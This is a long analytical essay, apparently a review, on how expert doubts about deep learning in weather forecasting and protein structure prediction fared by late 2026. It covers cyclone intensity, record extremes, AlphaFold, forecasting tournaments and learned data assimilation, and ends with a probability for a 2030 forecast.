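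One reason for this is the blurring that meteorologists complained about in 2022, which weakens the strongest winds. The AIFS grid, with cells about 28 km across, is also too coarse to show a cyclone's inner core, where the winds are strongest. *Evaluating global machine learning models for tropical cyclone dynamics and thermodynamics* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2025) found that bias in the training data contributes too.

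A good forecast is still possible despite these problems. DeepMind's model has a grid as coarse as AIFS's, but it trained on records of nearly 5,000 real storms as well as on global weather data. In 2025 its intensity forecasts beat most other guidance available to NHC in the Atlantic and matched one of the best blends of models in the eastern Pacific, according to CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a summary from a research institute that works with NHC. In 2026, up to early September, its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's official ones, and a blend of several models was more accurate than either.

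Allen and colleagues found a solution that needed less computing. They left AIFS unchanged and trained a small second system to predict its errors, using storms from 2016 to 2024. The second system uses the AIFS forecast for the area around the storm and some information about the storm's current state to estimate how much to add to the wind speed. Claude Fable 5, an AI model working as a coding agent, designed and built it in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

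| Average error in maximum wind speed, 2025 (knots) | All storms | Atlantic and eastern Pacific | Rapid intensification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 28.9 | 35.3 | 71.1 |
| AIFS with the correction | 10.8 | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 10.2 | 10.7 | 23.8 |
| NHC official forecast | – | 10.7 | 20.1 |

The differences between the last three rows are not statistically significant. The AIFS forecasts must therefore have contained much of the information needed to predict a storm's strength, even though their wind speeds were far too low. Rapid intensification is still hard to predict, but it is no longer a particular weakness of learned models. In those cases, the corrected AIFS, DeepMind and NHC's human forecasters all underestimated the winds by about 20 knots.

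In August 2026, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues wrote in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that they still had to build a real-time version of the correction and extend it to the ensemble, so ECMWF's users could not yet rely on it. Lowry advised readers to distrust the intensity forecasts from ECMWF's learned ensemble for the rest of the season.

### Weather beyond the record

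*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of Palmer's worry about unprecedented weather. For every land grid cell and calendar month, the team found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the models had trained. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

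One study compared HRES, the IFS's single forecast, with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a Chinese model called FuXi. The learned models did better than HRES on most measures across all weather. But HRES did better on record-breaking weather at nearly every range, by the widest margin in the first few days, even though the learned models had the advantage of starting from ERA5, which includes later observations. The learned models predicted too few records, and the ones they did predict were too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

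Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days can be misleading, because it rewards a forecaster who predicts a record every day. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran other tests that also penalised false alarms, and HRES still scored best. They concluded that networks have trouble extrapolating, while physical equations hold in any weather. Team member Sebastian Engelke said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

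The result is convincing for these models, but poor extrapolation may not be the main reason for it. GraphCast and the others are trained to minimise their average error, so they predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C. If the temperature reaches a record 42°C, that forecast is three degrees too low, even though it was based on the correct odds. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes predict 42°C.

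One detail of the study supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that had received extra training on ECMWF's analyses from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes 2020, one of the test years. This version didn't need to extrapolate for 2020 because it had already trained on the records it was predicting. It still did worse than HRES, so its weaker performance must have had another cause.

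Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They used forecasts of air temperature over land, up to five days ahead, for all of 2022. The forecasts came from two Google models, the operational version of GenCast and its successor, WeatherNext 2, and from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. All three started from ECMWF's operational analyses.

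This time the learned models did better than ECMWF's ensemble. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, during a severe European heatwave, London was hotter than in any of ECMWF's forecasts from just 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles, especially GenCast, gave a good chance of temperatures close to the real one.

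A model could also catch more heat records by predicting heat everywhere, so Wessel and colleagues checked whether the predicted probabilities matched how often records occurred. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as ECMWF's ensemble predicted three days ahead, but 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, which is close to the ideal ratio of 1.

Part of the gap came from a known fault in ECMWF's raw ensemble, whose members are too similar to one another near the ground. Weather services usually correct this with statistics before publishing a forecast. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction, the share of missed records fell to between 9% and 16%, as good as the learned models' share. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its overall scores for extreme heat stayed below those of the learned models.

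The ranking also depends on which temperature data the forecasts are checked against. For 2022, ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the two Google models lost most of their lead, and ECMWF's ensemble was better at predicting records at midnight UTC. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, where the learned models scored 7% to 19% better than ECMWF's ensemble at predicting records three to three and a half days ahead. But 62% to 63% of the station records were hotter than anything in ECMWF's ensemble, and about half were hotter than anything in the learned ensembles, so even the learned models will often fail to predict a record in a particular town.

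The two studies are compatible. A single learned forecast predicts record weather poorly because it is close to an average, but a learned ensemble can predict at least record heat well. Wessel and colleagues covered only one year and only temperature, which varies smoothly from place to place. They did not test cold, wind or rain, and did not rule out that learned models have some trouble extrapolating.

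AI weather models can have trouble extrapolating to extreme events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a version of FourCastNet on data without any strong tropical cyclones, and it then forecast Category 5 storms poorly (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). This is better evidence about extrapolation than any count of records, because the researchers controlled the training data.

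But weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather elsewhere in a global model's training data. In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the largest amount in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast and AIFS predicted it up to eight days ahead. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sun and others attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. Similar weather in other places also made 40 years of data more informative than the sceptics had expected, but it would not help with an event that had no counterpart anywhere on Earth.

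### Right place, wrong strength

Messori and colleagues searched the scientific literature on 30 October 2026 for studies that compared learned and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. They found 646 different papers and kept 73. Learned models mostly did better on hot and cold extremes and on the tracks of tropical cyclones. Physics-based models tended to do better on the strength of an event, and they were still better on record-breaking weather.

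The finding about records is the weakest of these. Only a handful of the 73 papers deal with such events, and almost all of those tested models that give a single forecast. The review also left out preprints, including the work of Wessel and colleagues. Because peer review takes time, a survey of published papers in a field that changes this fast will always make the older method look a little better.

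The contrast between position and strength has more support, because it appears in many kinds of weather. In December 2022 a violent cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and location better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models made the temperature change across the front too gradual. When the Chinese province of Henan had record rain in July 2021, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but predicted too little of it. Learned models also locate atmospheric rivers well, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to western coasts, but they make them too small, too weak and too smooth.

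Thorpe's worry that learned forecasts would not be physically consistent also has some recent support. For the European windstorm Poly, a regional learned model missed the strongest winds near the centre, and its winds and pressures did not fit together as the laws of motion require. Some comparisons may exaggerate such problems, because researchers designed many of the programs that detect weather features to work on the output of physics-based models.

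Which kind of model is more useful can depend on the user. HRES catches more extremes than AIFS but gives more false alarms, so it is the better guide when precautions are cheap, such as covering garden plants before a frost. AIFS is better when precautions cost a lot compared with the possible damage, as when a factory has to shut down.

Many of the best results came from combining learned and physics-based models, as Palmer guessed in 2024. During floods in northern China in July 2023, a detailed regional physics-based model gave useful warnings of 400 mm of rain only three days ahead when it took the weather at its edges from the American global model, but 8.5 days ahead when it used Pangu-Weather instead. Pangu-Weather, a learned model, predicted the large-scale pattern, and the regional model used that to calculate the rainfall.

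### Whether seasonal forecasts fell first

Chantry and colleagues, like other sceptics, had expected machine learning to overtake physics-based models in seasonal forecasting before medium-range forecasting. They were partly right about El Niño, which a neural network from South Korea predicted up to about a year and a half ahead in 2019, better than the physics-based models of the time. For the atmosphere as a whole, machine learning overtook physics-based models in medium-range forecasting first, and the two are still close in skill for forecasts more than two weeks ahead.

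The papers that Messori and colleagues reviewed show that learned and physics-based models are closely matched. Two learned models matched ECMWF's physics-based model at predicting the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical rain, three weeks or more ahead. In the western United States, learned models beat physics-based ones on average, but they made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well. In ECMWF's 2025 real-time contest for forecasts a few weeks ahead, the winner was a hybrid that applied a learned correction to both ECMWF's physics-based model and its learned model, AIFS. It beat AIFS alone and six weather centres.

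There is less evidence about forecasts for whole seasons. Zhang and colleagues mention a learned seasonal model that performed poorly when the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly affects European winters, went outside the range in the model's training data.

The sceptics' argument about the shortage of data is much stronger for seasonal forecasts than for short-range ones, and they gave it too little weight when they expected deep learning to overtake physics-based models in seasonal forecasting first. A network learning to forecast six hours ahead can learn from millions of regional examples, but there have been fewer than 50 winters since 1979. Dividing the globe into regions adds little information, because a seasonal forecast depends on slow changes in the oceans that affect many regions at once.

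### The objection that folding was not solved

In November 2020 DeepMind announced that it had solved the 50-year-old problem of predicting protein structure. Within days, several structural biologists objected. They agreed that AlphaFold2 was a great advance, but only about two thirds of its predictions were as good as an experimental structure, and they thought nobody could tell which ones without doing the experiment. The average error was about 1.6 Å, but drug design requires atomic positions accurate to within about 0.3 Å. They also expected AlphaFold2 to have trouble with unusual folds, and it could not yet reliably predict complexes of several proteins.

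The worry about not knowing which predictions to trust was mistaken. Since DeepMind released AlphaFold2 in July 2021, biologists have used its error estimates to decide which parts of a prediction to rely on. The critics also overestimated the problem of unusual folds, as the scores for the hardest proteins at CASP14 had already suggested.

Predicting protein complexes well took longer. DeepMind released a version of AlphaFold2 for them in 2021, and many groups built on it. At CASP15 in 2022, the main score for the contacts between proteins in a complex was nearly double its 2020 level. Antibodies attached to their targets were still difficult to predict at CASP16 in 2024. This makes sense because an antibody and the virus it binds to do not evolve together over millions of years, so no coevolution signal shows where they touch.

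The strongest objection was about drugs. A protein's binding pocket often changes shape when a drug enters it, so even an accurate structure of the empty protein can be wrong about the pocket's shape once the drug is bound. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts the protein and the small molecule together and often places the molecule well.

It is less clear that such programs have learned why a molecule binds. In 2025, chemists at the University of Basel tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place with others that can't. Little was left to keep ATP in the pocket, but the programs still placed it there. The programs had evidently learned where ATP usually sits in proteins of this kind, and relied on that more than on the forces between atoms. Drug companies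 usually want predictions for molecules and pockets that nobody has seen together before, where relying on familiar positions is most likely to mislead.

Deep learning has made the least progress on RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. When CASP first included RNA in 2022, the best groups relied on human experts and older methods, and they beat the deep learning programs. In 2024, predictions were still good mainly when a similar RNA structure was already known. Biologists know far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so a network has much less to learn from. The sceptics' argument about the shortage of data has held up better for RNA than for weather.

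Many proteins also move between several shapes as they work, while AlphaFold2 usually predicts only one. In 2025 Microsoft published BioEmu, a program that generates many possible shapes for a protein and estimates how common each one is. It learned partly from physics-based simulations of moving proteins, much as neural weather models learned from a reanalysis that a physics-based model had helped produce. Simulation therefore remains useful for producing training data, even where a neural network replaces it for prediction.

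The critics were also right that predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how it folds. None of these programs reliably shows the order in which the parts of a chain come together. AlQuraishi made the same distinction in 2020. DeepMind had solved the part of the problem that CASP measures, which was also the part most biologists needed.

### The doubts in late 2026

| Doubt or expectation | Standing | Main reason |
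|---|---|---|
| Learned models will not compete with physics-based ones at medium range | Refuted | They win on most standard scores and run in daily service |
| Networks are too unstable for forecasting | Refuted | Weather centres run them every day |
| Forty years of weather are too little to learn from | Narrowed | They are enough for ordinary weather, but not for events with no counterpart anywhere |
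| Learned models make storms too weak | Narrowed | Special training or a simple correction brings them level with official forecasts; rapid intensification defeats everyone |
| Learned models can't forecast record-breaking weather | Narrowed | Single forecasts do worse than HRES, but learned ensembles did better on record heat in 2022; cold, wind and rain need similar tests |
| Nothing makes a learned forecast obey physical laws | Standing | Fronts come out too smooth, and winds and pressures sometimes don't match |
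| Nobody can explain how a network reaches its forecast | Standing | DeepMind calls the accuracy of its coarse cyclone model an open research question |
| Seasonal forecasts will fall before medium-range ones | Refuted, except for El Niño | Learned models won at medium range first |
| Learned models can't replace the whole forecasting process | Standing | The best global models still start from a physics-based analysis |
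| Users can't tell which protein predictions to trust | Refuted | AlphaFold2 estimates its own errors |
| Predicted structures are not good enough for designing drugs | Narrowed | Newer programs often place small molecules well, but may fail on unfamiliar ones |
| Complexes are out of reach | Narrowed | Scores nearly doubled by 2022; antibodies were still hard in 2024 |
| Deep learning can't predict RNA structures reliably | Standing at CASP16 in 2024 | Good predictions mostly needed a similar known structure |
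| Predicting one shape misses how proteins move | Narrowed | Newer programs generate many shapes, partly by learning from simulations |
| Predicting the structure does not explain folding | Standing | The programs predict the result, not the process |

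## What the two cases imply for forecasting other fields

Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction are poor evidence of how often experts are wrong to doubt that neural networks will succeed in their field. People retell these two stories because the doubters were wrong, and few people write about cases where such doubts were correct.

### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose experts in many fields publish 1,000 doubts, each saying that no learned model will match the established method within five years. Suppose also that half of the doubts that prove wrong become famous, but only 2% of those that prove right do. The table shows the effect of these invented figures for three failure rates.

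| Doubts that prove wrong | Famous and wrong | Famous and right | Share of famous doubts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 | 16 | 86% |
| 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 250 | 10 | 96% |

If 95% of expert doubts are right, but a wrong doubt is 25 times as likely as a right one to become famous, someone who hears only of the famous cases would think that most doubts fail. The odds that a famous doubt was wrong would be 25 times the odds for doubts in general. Dividing the odds for famous doubts by 25 would recover the true odds, but nobody has measured the real factor.

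Doubts without a date add to the distortion. Events could disprove Palmer's prediction that AI would never seriously compete with NWP at seven to ten days, but could never confirm it. Any list of open-ended doubts that events have settled will therefore contain only wrong ones. The eight opinions from weather scientists are also much weaker evidence than eight separate cases would be, because they mostly concerned the same event and several shared an author.

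Studying only fields where deep learning succeeded can also make good reasons for doubt look bad. "There is too little data" was still a good reason to expect deep learning to do poorly on RNA at CASP in 2024, but someone who knew only the history of weather forecasting might conclude that it is always a bad argument.

A fair estimate needs forecasts that people wrote down before the outcome was known, each with a date and a probability. Someone then has to score all of them, including the dull ones.

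### Surveys and tournaments

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times about when machines will reach various abilities. In 2016 it surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the date barely changed, to 2060. A year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers responded and the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

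The forecast moved 13 years earlier in a single year, which suggests that many researchers had underestimated the pace of progress, though it can't prove this because the event has not happened yet. Some shorter-term forecasts from 2016 are easier to check. The researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047 when the question was about outperforming people at every task, but 2116 when it was about automating every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. It suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date, and that a single expert's answer deserves less weight than its precision implies.

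In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise, a tournament with 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and 80 superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. From June to October they gave probabilities, explained their reasons to one another and revised their forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that events have since settled. Four of those 38 were about what AI systems could do.

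| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

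The experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI all four times. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The same rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are not independent tests.

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

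Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Someone who knows only that a forecaster is an expert therefore can't tell whether to adjust the forecast up or down.

Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumes nothing will change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit these rules.

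A forecaster can have a good average record and still miss the change that matters most. Someone who predicted every year that learned models would not beat the IFS in the next twelve months would have been right for decades and wrong only in 2022, and would score well under most scoring systems.

The tournament's AI experts specialized in the technology, as did the computing specialists who were optimistic at Oxford in 2019, whereas Palmer specialized in the field that the technology was about to enter. The tournament did not compare these two kinds of expert, so it doesn't show which kind to believe about whether a field is ready for deep learning. The institute has followed it with a panel that surveys AI experts repeatedly, which will also show how quickly they change their minds.

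### Where optimism was the mistake

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2021 networks could match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding signs of breast cancer in mammograms, but hospitals still employed radiologists and trained new ones. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

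Hinton treated a prediction about a task as a prediction about a job. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the medical history and discuss the result with other doctors. Learned weather models likewise took over only one step of the workflow. Training a radiologist takes years, so a hospital that had followed Hinton's advice could not have quickly reversed the decision.

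Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim found more systematic optimism in 2024, when they reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In 76 papers, researchers reported that their network had beaten a standard numerical method. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of these papers (79%) had used a weak baseline, which made the comparison too favorable to the network. A fair test uses an efficient numerical method for the problem and compares the two methods at equal accuracy or equal speed.

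Suppose a conventional program solves a two-dimensional flow in 64 seconds, and a network produces a rougher answer in one second. The network looks 64 times as fast, but the conventional program can also run faster by producing a rougher answer. If the grid spacing doubles, the program has a quarter as many points to calculate and can take time steps twice as long, so it needs only 8 seconds. Doubling the spacing again reduces the time to one second. If the program's answer is still as accurate as the network's, the network has no speed advantage.

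McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers often don't publish their failures, so the published record in that field makes machine learning look better than it is. Famous reversals similarly exaggerate how foolish the doubters were.

Pangu-Weather's lead shrank too when ECMWF ran the comparison, but the model remained roughly level with the IFS on large-scale weather. One reason is that the IFS is a very strong baseline. Another is that fluid researchers usually know their equations exactly and train the network on the output of a conventional program, so the network can be faster than that program but not more accurate. In weather forecasting, nobody has exact equations for clouds and turbulence on a coarse grid, and the atmospheric states in ERA5 have been corrected with observations, so a learned model can be more accurate than the physics-based model as well as faster.

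### A belief about multiplication

In October 2026 an AI system overturned a different kind of expert belief. Mathematicians have long asked how the number of steps needed to multiply two numbers grows with their length, *n*. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. In 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov suspected that no method could do fundamentally better, but a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, soon proved him wrong.

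Scientific American illustrates Karatsuba's trick with 12 × 34. The school method needs four small products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba calculated only the first and last, 3 and 8, along with (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, the sum of the two missing products. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408, after three multiplications instead of four. For long numbers, repeating the trick at every level saves a lot of work.

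In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that n log n steps would be enough to multiply two n-digit integers. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this half a century later with the algorithm in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Most specialists believed that no algorithm could be faster. OpenAI then published an AI-generated algorithm that needs only about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a small positive constant.

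Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, found the new bound plausible. He remarked that most of OpenAI's other new results "were at least supposed to be true", while this one was not. On 24 November OpenAI followed it with a result on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves and is central to fast multiplication. In the standard theoretical model, the minimum number of steps is about n times the square root of log n. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked it. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, describes the October result on the transform as an advance in a very theoretical sense, so it won't make everyday devices faster yet.

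The belief about multiplication was as false in 1971 as in 2025, because a mathematical limit doesn't depend on the date. Whether a field is ready for deep learning does depend on the date, because more observations, better chips or a new kind of network could make a doubt that was correct in 2010 wrong by 2020. A proof also settles a mathematical question permanently, while a network's failure may show only that the network was too small.

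Specialists in multiplication had believed that no faster algorithm existed; they had not doubted AI's ability to find one. A forecast of the discovery would have needed two probabilities, one that a faster algorithm existed and one that somebody would find it in time if it did. If these were, say, 10% and 20%, the forecast would be 2%. When judging ripeness, it also helps to ask separately whether success is possible and whether anyone will achieve it by a given date.

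Both kinds of belief often rest on a long record of failure, and how informative that record is depends on the search that produced it. Fifty years without a faster algorithm was good evidence of what people could find by hand, but it became weaker evidence of what could be found once there was a new way to search. CASP's record had already weakened as evidence in the same way when DeepMind joined.

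### A live question: data assimilation

*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that most AI weather models still start from an analysed state. Nobody yet knows whether learned systems will overtake physics-based data assimilation, so the question is a good test of any lessons drawn from the earlier cases.

*AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better forecast models could add one to two days of useful forecast, while better starting states could add four to five. Data assimilation, which produces those starting states, takes up roughly 40% of the computing in ECMWF's daily operations, according to *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026).

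*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) describes Aardvark Weather, which replaces the whole forecasting workflow with a chain of three networks. The first turns raw observations into a map of the present atmosphere, the second moves the map forward a day at a time, and the third turns it into forecasts for individual weather stations. Aardvark's training still relied heavily on NWP, because ERA5 supplied most of the correct answers, but once trained it needs only observations. It uses about 8% of the observations available to a conventional weather centre, and none made after the forecast begins.

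In tests on 2018 data, Aardvark matched or beat the American model GFS at most forecast ranges for every headline variable except Z500. It came close to HRES on most of them. It was weakest high in the atmosphere and in the first days of a forecast, and its longer forecasts were blurry. Allen and colleagues quoted Schultz and colleagues' remark about "fundamental breakthroughs" and said these were happening earlier than expected. Aardvark fits that description better than Pangu-Weather does, because it replaces the whole workflow, but it did not beat the best physics-based system.

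ECMWF has gone further by leaving reanalysis out of the training as well. In the winter of 2024–25, *An update on AI–DOP*, by McNally, Lessig and colleagues, reported the first skilful medium-range forecasts made from observations alone. ECMWF's network, GraphDOP, takes in 12 hours of observations and learns to predict what the instruments will measure over the next 12. Its training data contain no complete map of the atmosphere. To predict a satellite's reading over the Atlantic, it has to learn how that reading depends on the temperature, moisture and cloud below. Forecasters can then use it to predict wind or temperature anywhere, including places without instruments.

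A related ECMWF model, AIFS-DOP, has reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day, on a grid with a spacing of about 112 km. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that the model reproduced storm tracks, El Niño and the warming of the lower atmosphere. Its upper-level winds were nearly as accurate as ERA5's at the same resolution, but it made the air too humid in dry regions and lost some fine detail. ECMWF says ERA5 and ERA6 will remain the trusted source for training data.

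### The scores in 2026

GraphDOP already forecasts well near the ground. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) compared it with the IFS at the same resolution, using observations from June 2022 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. GraphDOP's temperature forecasts started with an error of 1.8°C, compared with 2.4°C for the IFS, and remained more accurate until day four. Its wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days. Higher up, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the IFS became more accurate, especially on Z500.

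The test somewhat overstates GraphDOP's skill. GraphDOP was trained to predict weather-station readings, while the IFS predicts averages over grid cells, which forecasters normally correct before using them for a particular town. June was also a favourable month for GraphDOP, whose errors are larger in winter, partly because it lacks observations of things like snow. By April 2026 it had better upper-air scores than the IFS at 12 hours, but its errors still grew faster than those of conventional forecasts.

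*FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai, has the most impressive headline result. It keeps the basic cycle of conventional data assimilation but uses neural networks for both parts. One network produces a six-hour forecast, and the other corrects it with new observations. The system ran on its own for a year from July 2023 and beat HRES on 91% of measures. Its Z500 forecasts stayed useful for 9.75 days, compared with 9.25 for HRES.

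Two details make FuXiWeather2's lead less certain. Xu and colleagues scored each system against its own analysis, and most of FuXiWeather2's observations extend to five hours after the nominal start of a forecast, two hours later than those for HRES. Gupta and colleagues found that choices about scoring and observation times can shift apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, which is at least as much as FuXiWeather2's 12-hour lead on Z500.

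In a stricter test, Xu's team checked FuXiWeather2's starting states against commercial satellite measurements that none of the systems being compared had used. Below the 300 hPa level, about 9 km up, its errors were smaller than those of ERA5, HRES and GFS. This is the best evidence so far that a network can estimate the present weather as well as 4D-Var does. However, the team trained the system partly on ERA5 and on satellite readings simulated from it, so the test does not show that a network can do this from observations alone.

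Gupta and colleagues tested the starting state separately. Their network, HealDA, turns 24 hours of observations into a map of the atmosphere in under a second. They gave this map to existing learned forecast models without retraining them, and the resulting forecasts lost less than a day of useful range compared with those that started from ERA5.

The size of that loss makes sense. Gupta's team describes a small error in the starting state as growing exponentially:

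error after *t* days ≈ starting error × 2^t

An error that doubles every day reaches any given size one day sooner if it starts twice as large. HealDA's Z500 maps differed from ERA5 by about 50 m²/s², compared with about 25 m²/s² for ECMWF's operational analysis. Gupta's team estimates that learned starting states in general have about twice ERA5's true error.

A learned ensemble that Gupta's team ran from HealDA's maps also trailed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by less than a day. Testing the starting state separately shows where the loss comes from. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) points out that developers can tell where to improve a forecast if they know whether its uncertainty comes from the observations or from the model.

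These comparisons also leave out the strongest competitors, which are learned models that start from a physics-based analysis. Those models usually do better than HRES and the IFS ensemble, which are physics-based throughout. A system can therefore beat HRES because its forecast network is good, even if its starting state is worse. A learned starting state overtakes data assimilation only if it produces better forecasts than ECMWF's analysis when the same model is run from each.

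### Applying the lessons

There is probably enough usable data. ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, according to Boucher and colleagues, so a network that reads them directly could learn things that ERA5 doesn't contain. But satellites last only a few years, and their replacements measure differently. FuXiWeather2's developers had five years of suitable observations and had to simulate some of those. Regions with few weather stations are also difficult. When Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 on station readings, its temperature forecasts had strong biases in places like the Andes and the Himalayas. They fixed this by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour, with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts.

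Estimating the present weather is also largely a local problem, which favours learning. The temperature over Paris affects measurements nearby, and the link between a satellite's reading and the air below it follows the same physics everywhere. Older observations are harder to use because the air they measured has since moved. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional data assimilation effectively draws on the last four days, in which time a strong jet stream can carry air about 17,000 km. FuXiWeather2 carries older information forward in its own six-hour forecasts, so each correction needs only recent observations. Aardvark and HealDA start afresh from at most a day of data, which may explain part of their deficit.

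The gap has narrowed quickly. ECMWF produced its first skilful forecasts from observations alone in the winter of 2024–25, drew level with the IFS at 12 hours a year later and was ahead by April 2026. The remaining gap is just under a day, which would take conventional forecasting about a decade to close. Learned forecast models made a similar gain in about a year. But these systems have used different data, grids and scores, so their results don't form a proper trend, and earlier attempts to extend trend lines showed that the predicted date can depend heavily on the choice of curve.

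Developers still have several obvious things to try. For GraphDOP, Boucher's team plans to cover a longer stretch of observations by feeding earlier forecasts back in, and to train with a score designed for ensembles. The team has also yet to make full use of some valuable satellite data. None of this requires a new idea, since FuXiWeather2 already feeds earlier forecasts back in and ECMWF's learned ensemble already trains with such a score. Zhao and colleagues showed with regional forecasts for the United States and Europe that the approach already works well where instrument networks are dense.

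Weather forecasting is weakest in its lack of an agreed way to score forecasts. Developers judge their systems against ERA5, their own analyses or station readings, and each choice favours some systems over others. A network that imitates ERA5 can't score better than ERA5 if ERA5 is treated as the truth. Forecasters could adopt CASP's solution by setting aside some observations that no competitor may use and scoring live forecasts against them for a full year. Xu's test with commercial satellite data shows this is practical.

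### A forecast to 2030

A more precise question is whether, by the end of 2030, a global system that runs without a physics-based weather model will make better medium-range forecasts than the best learned model that starts from a physics-based analysis. Training on ERA5 is allowed. The test should cover a full year, include Z500 and winds high in the atmosphere, and rely on observations that neither system has used.

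Success is probably possible with the observations and methods that will exist by then. The starting error needs to fall by about half, most observations are still unused, and chaos theory gives no reason to prefer 4D-Var. The main reasons for doubt are regions with few observations and changing satellites. A reasonable probability is 75% to 90%.

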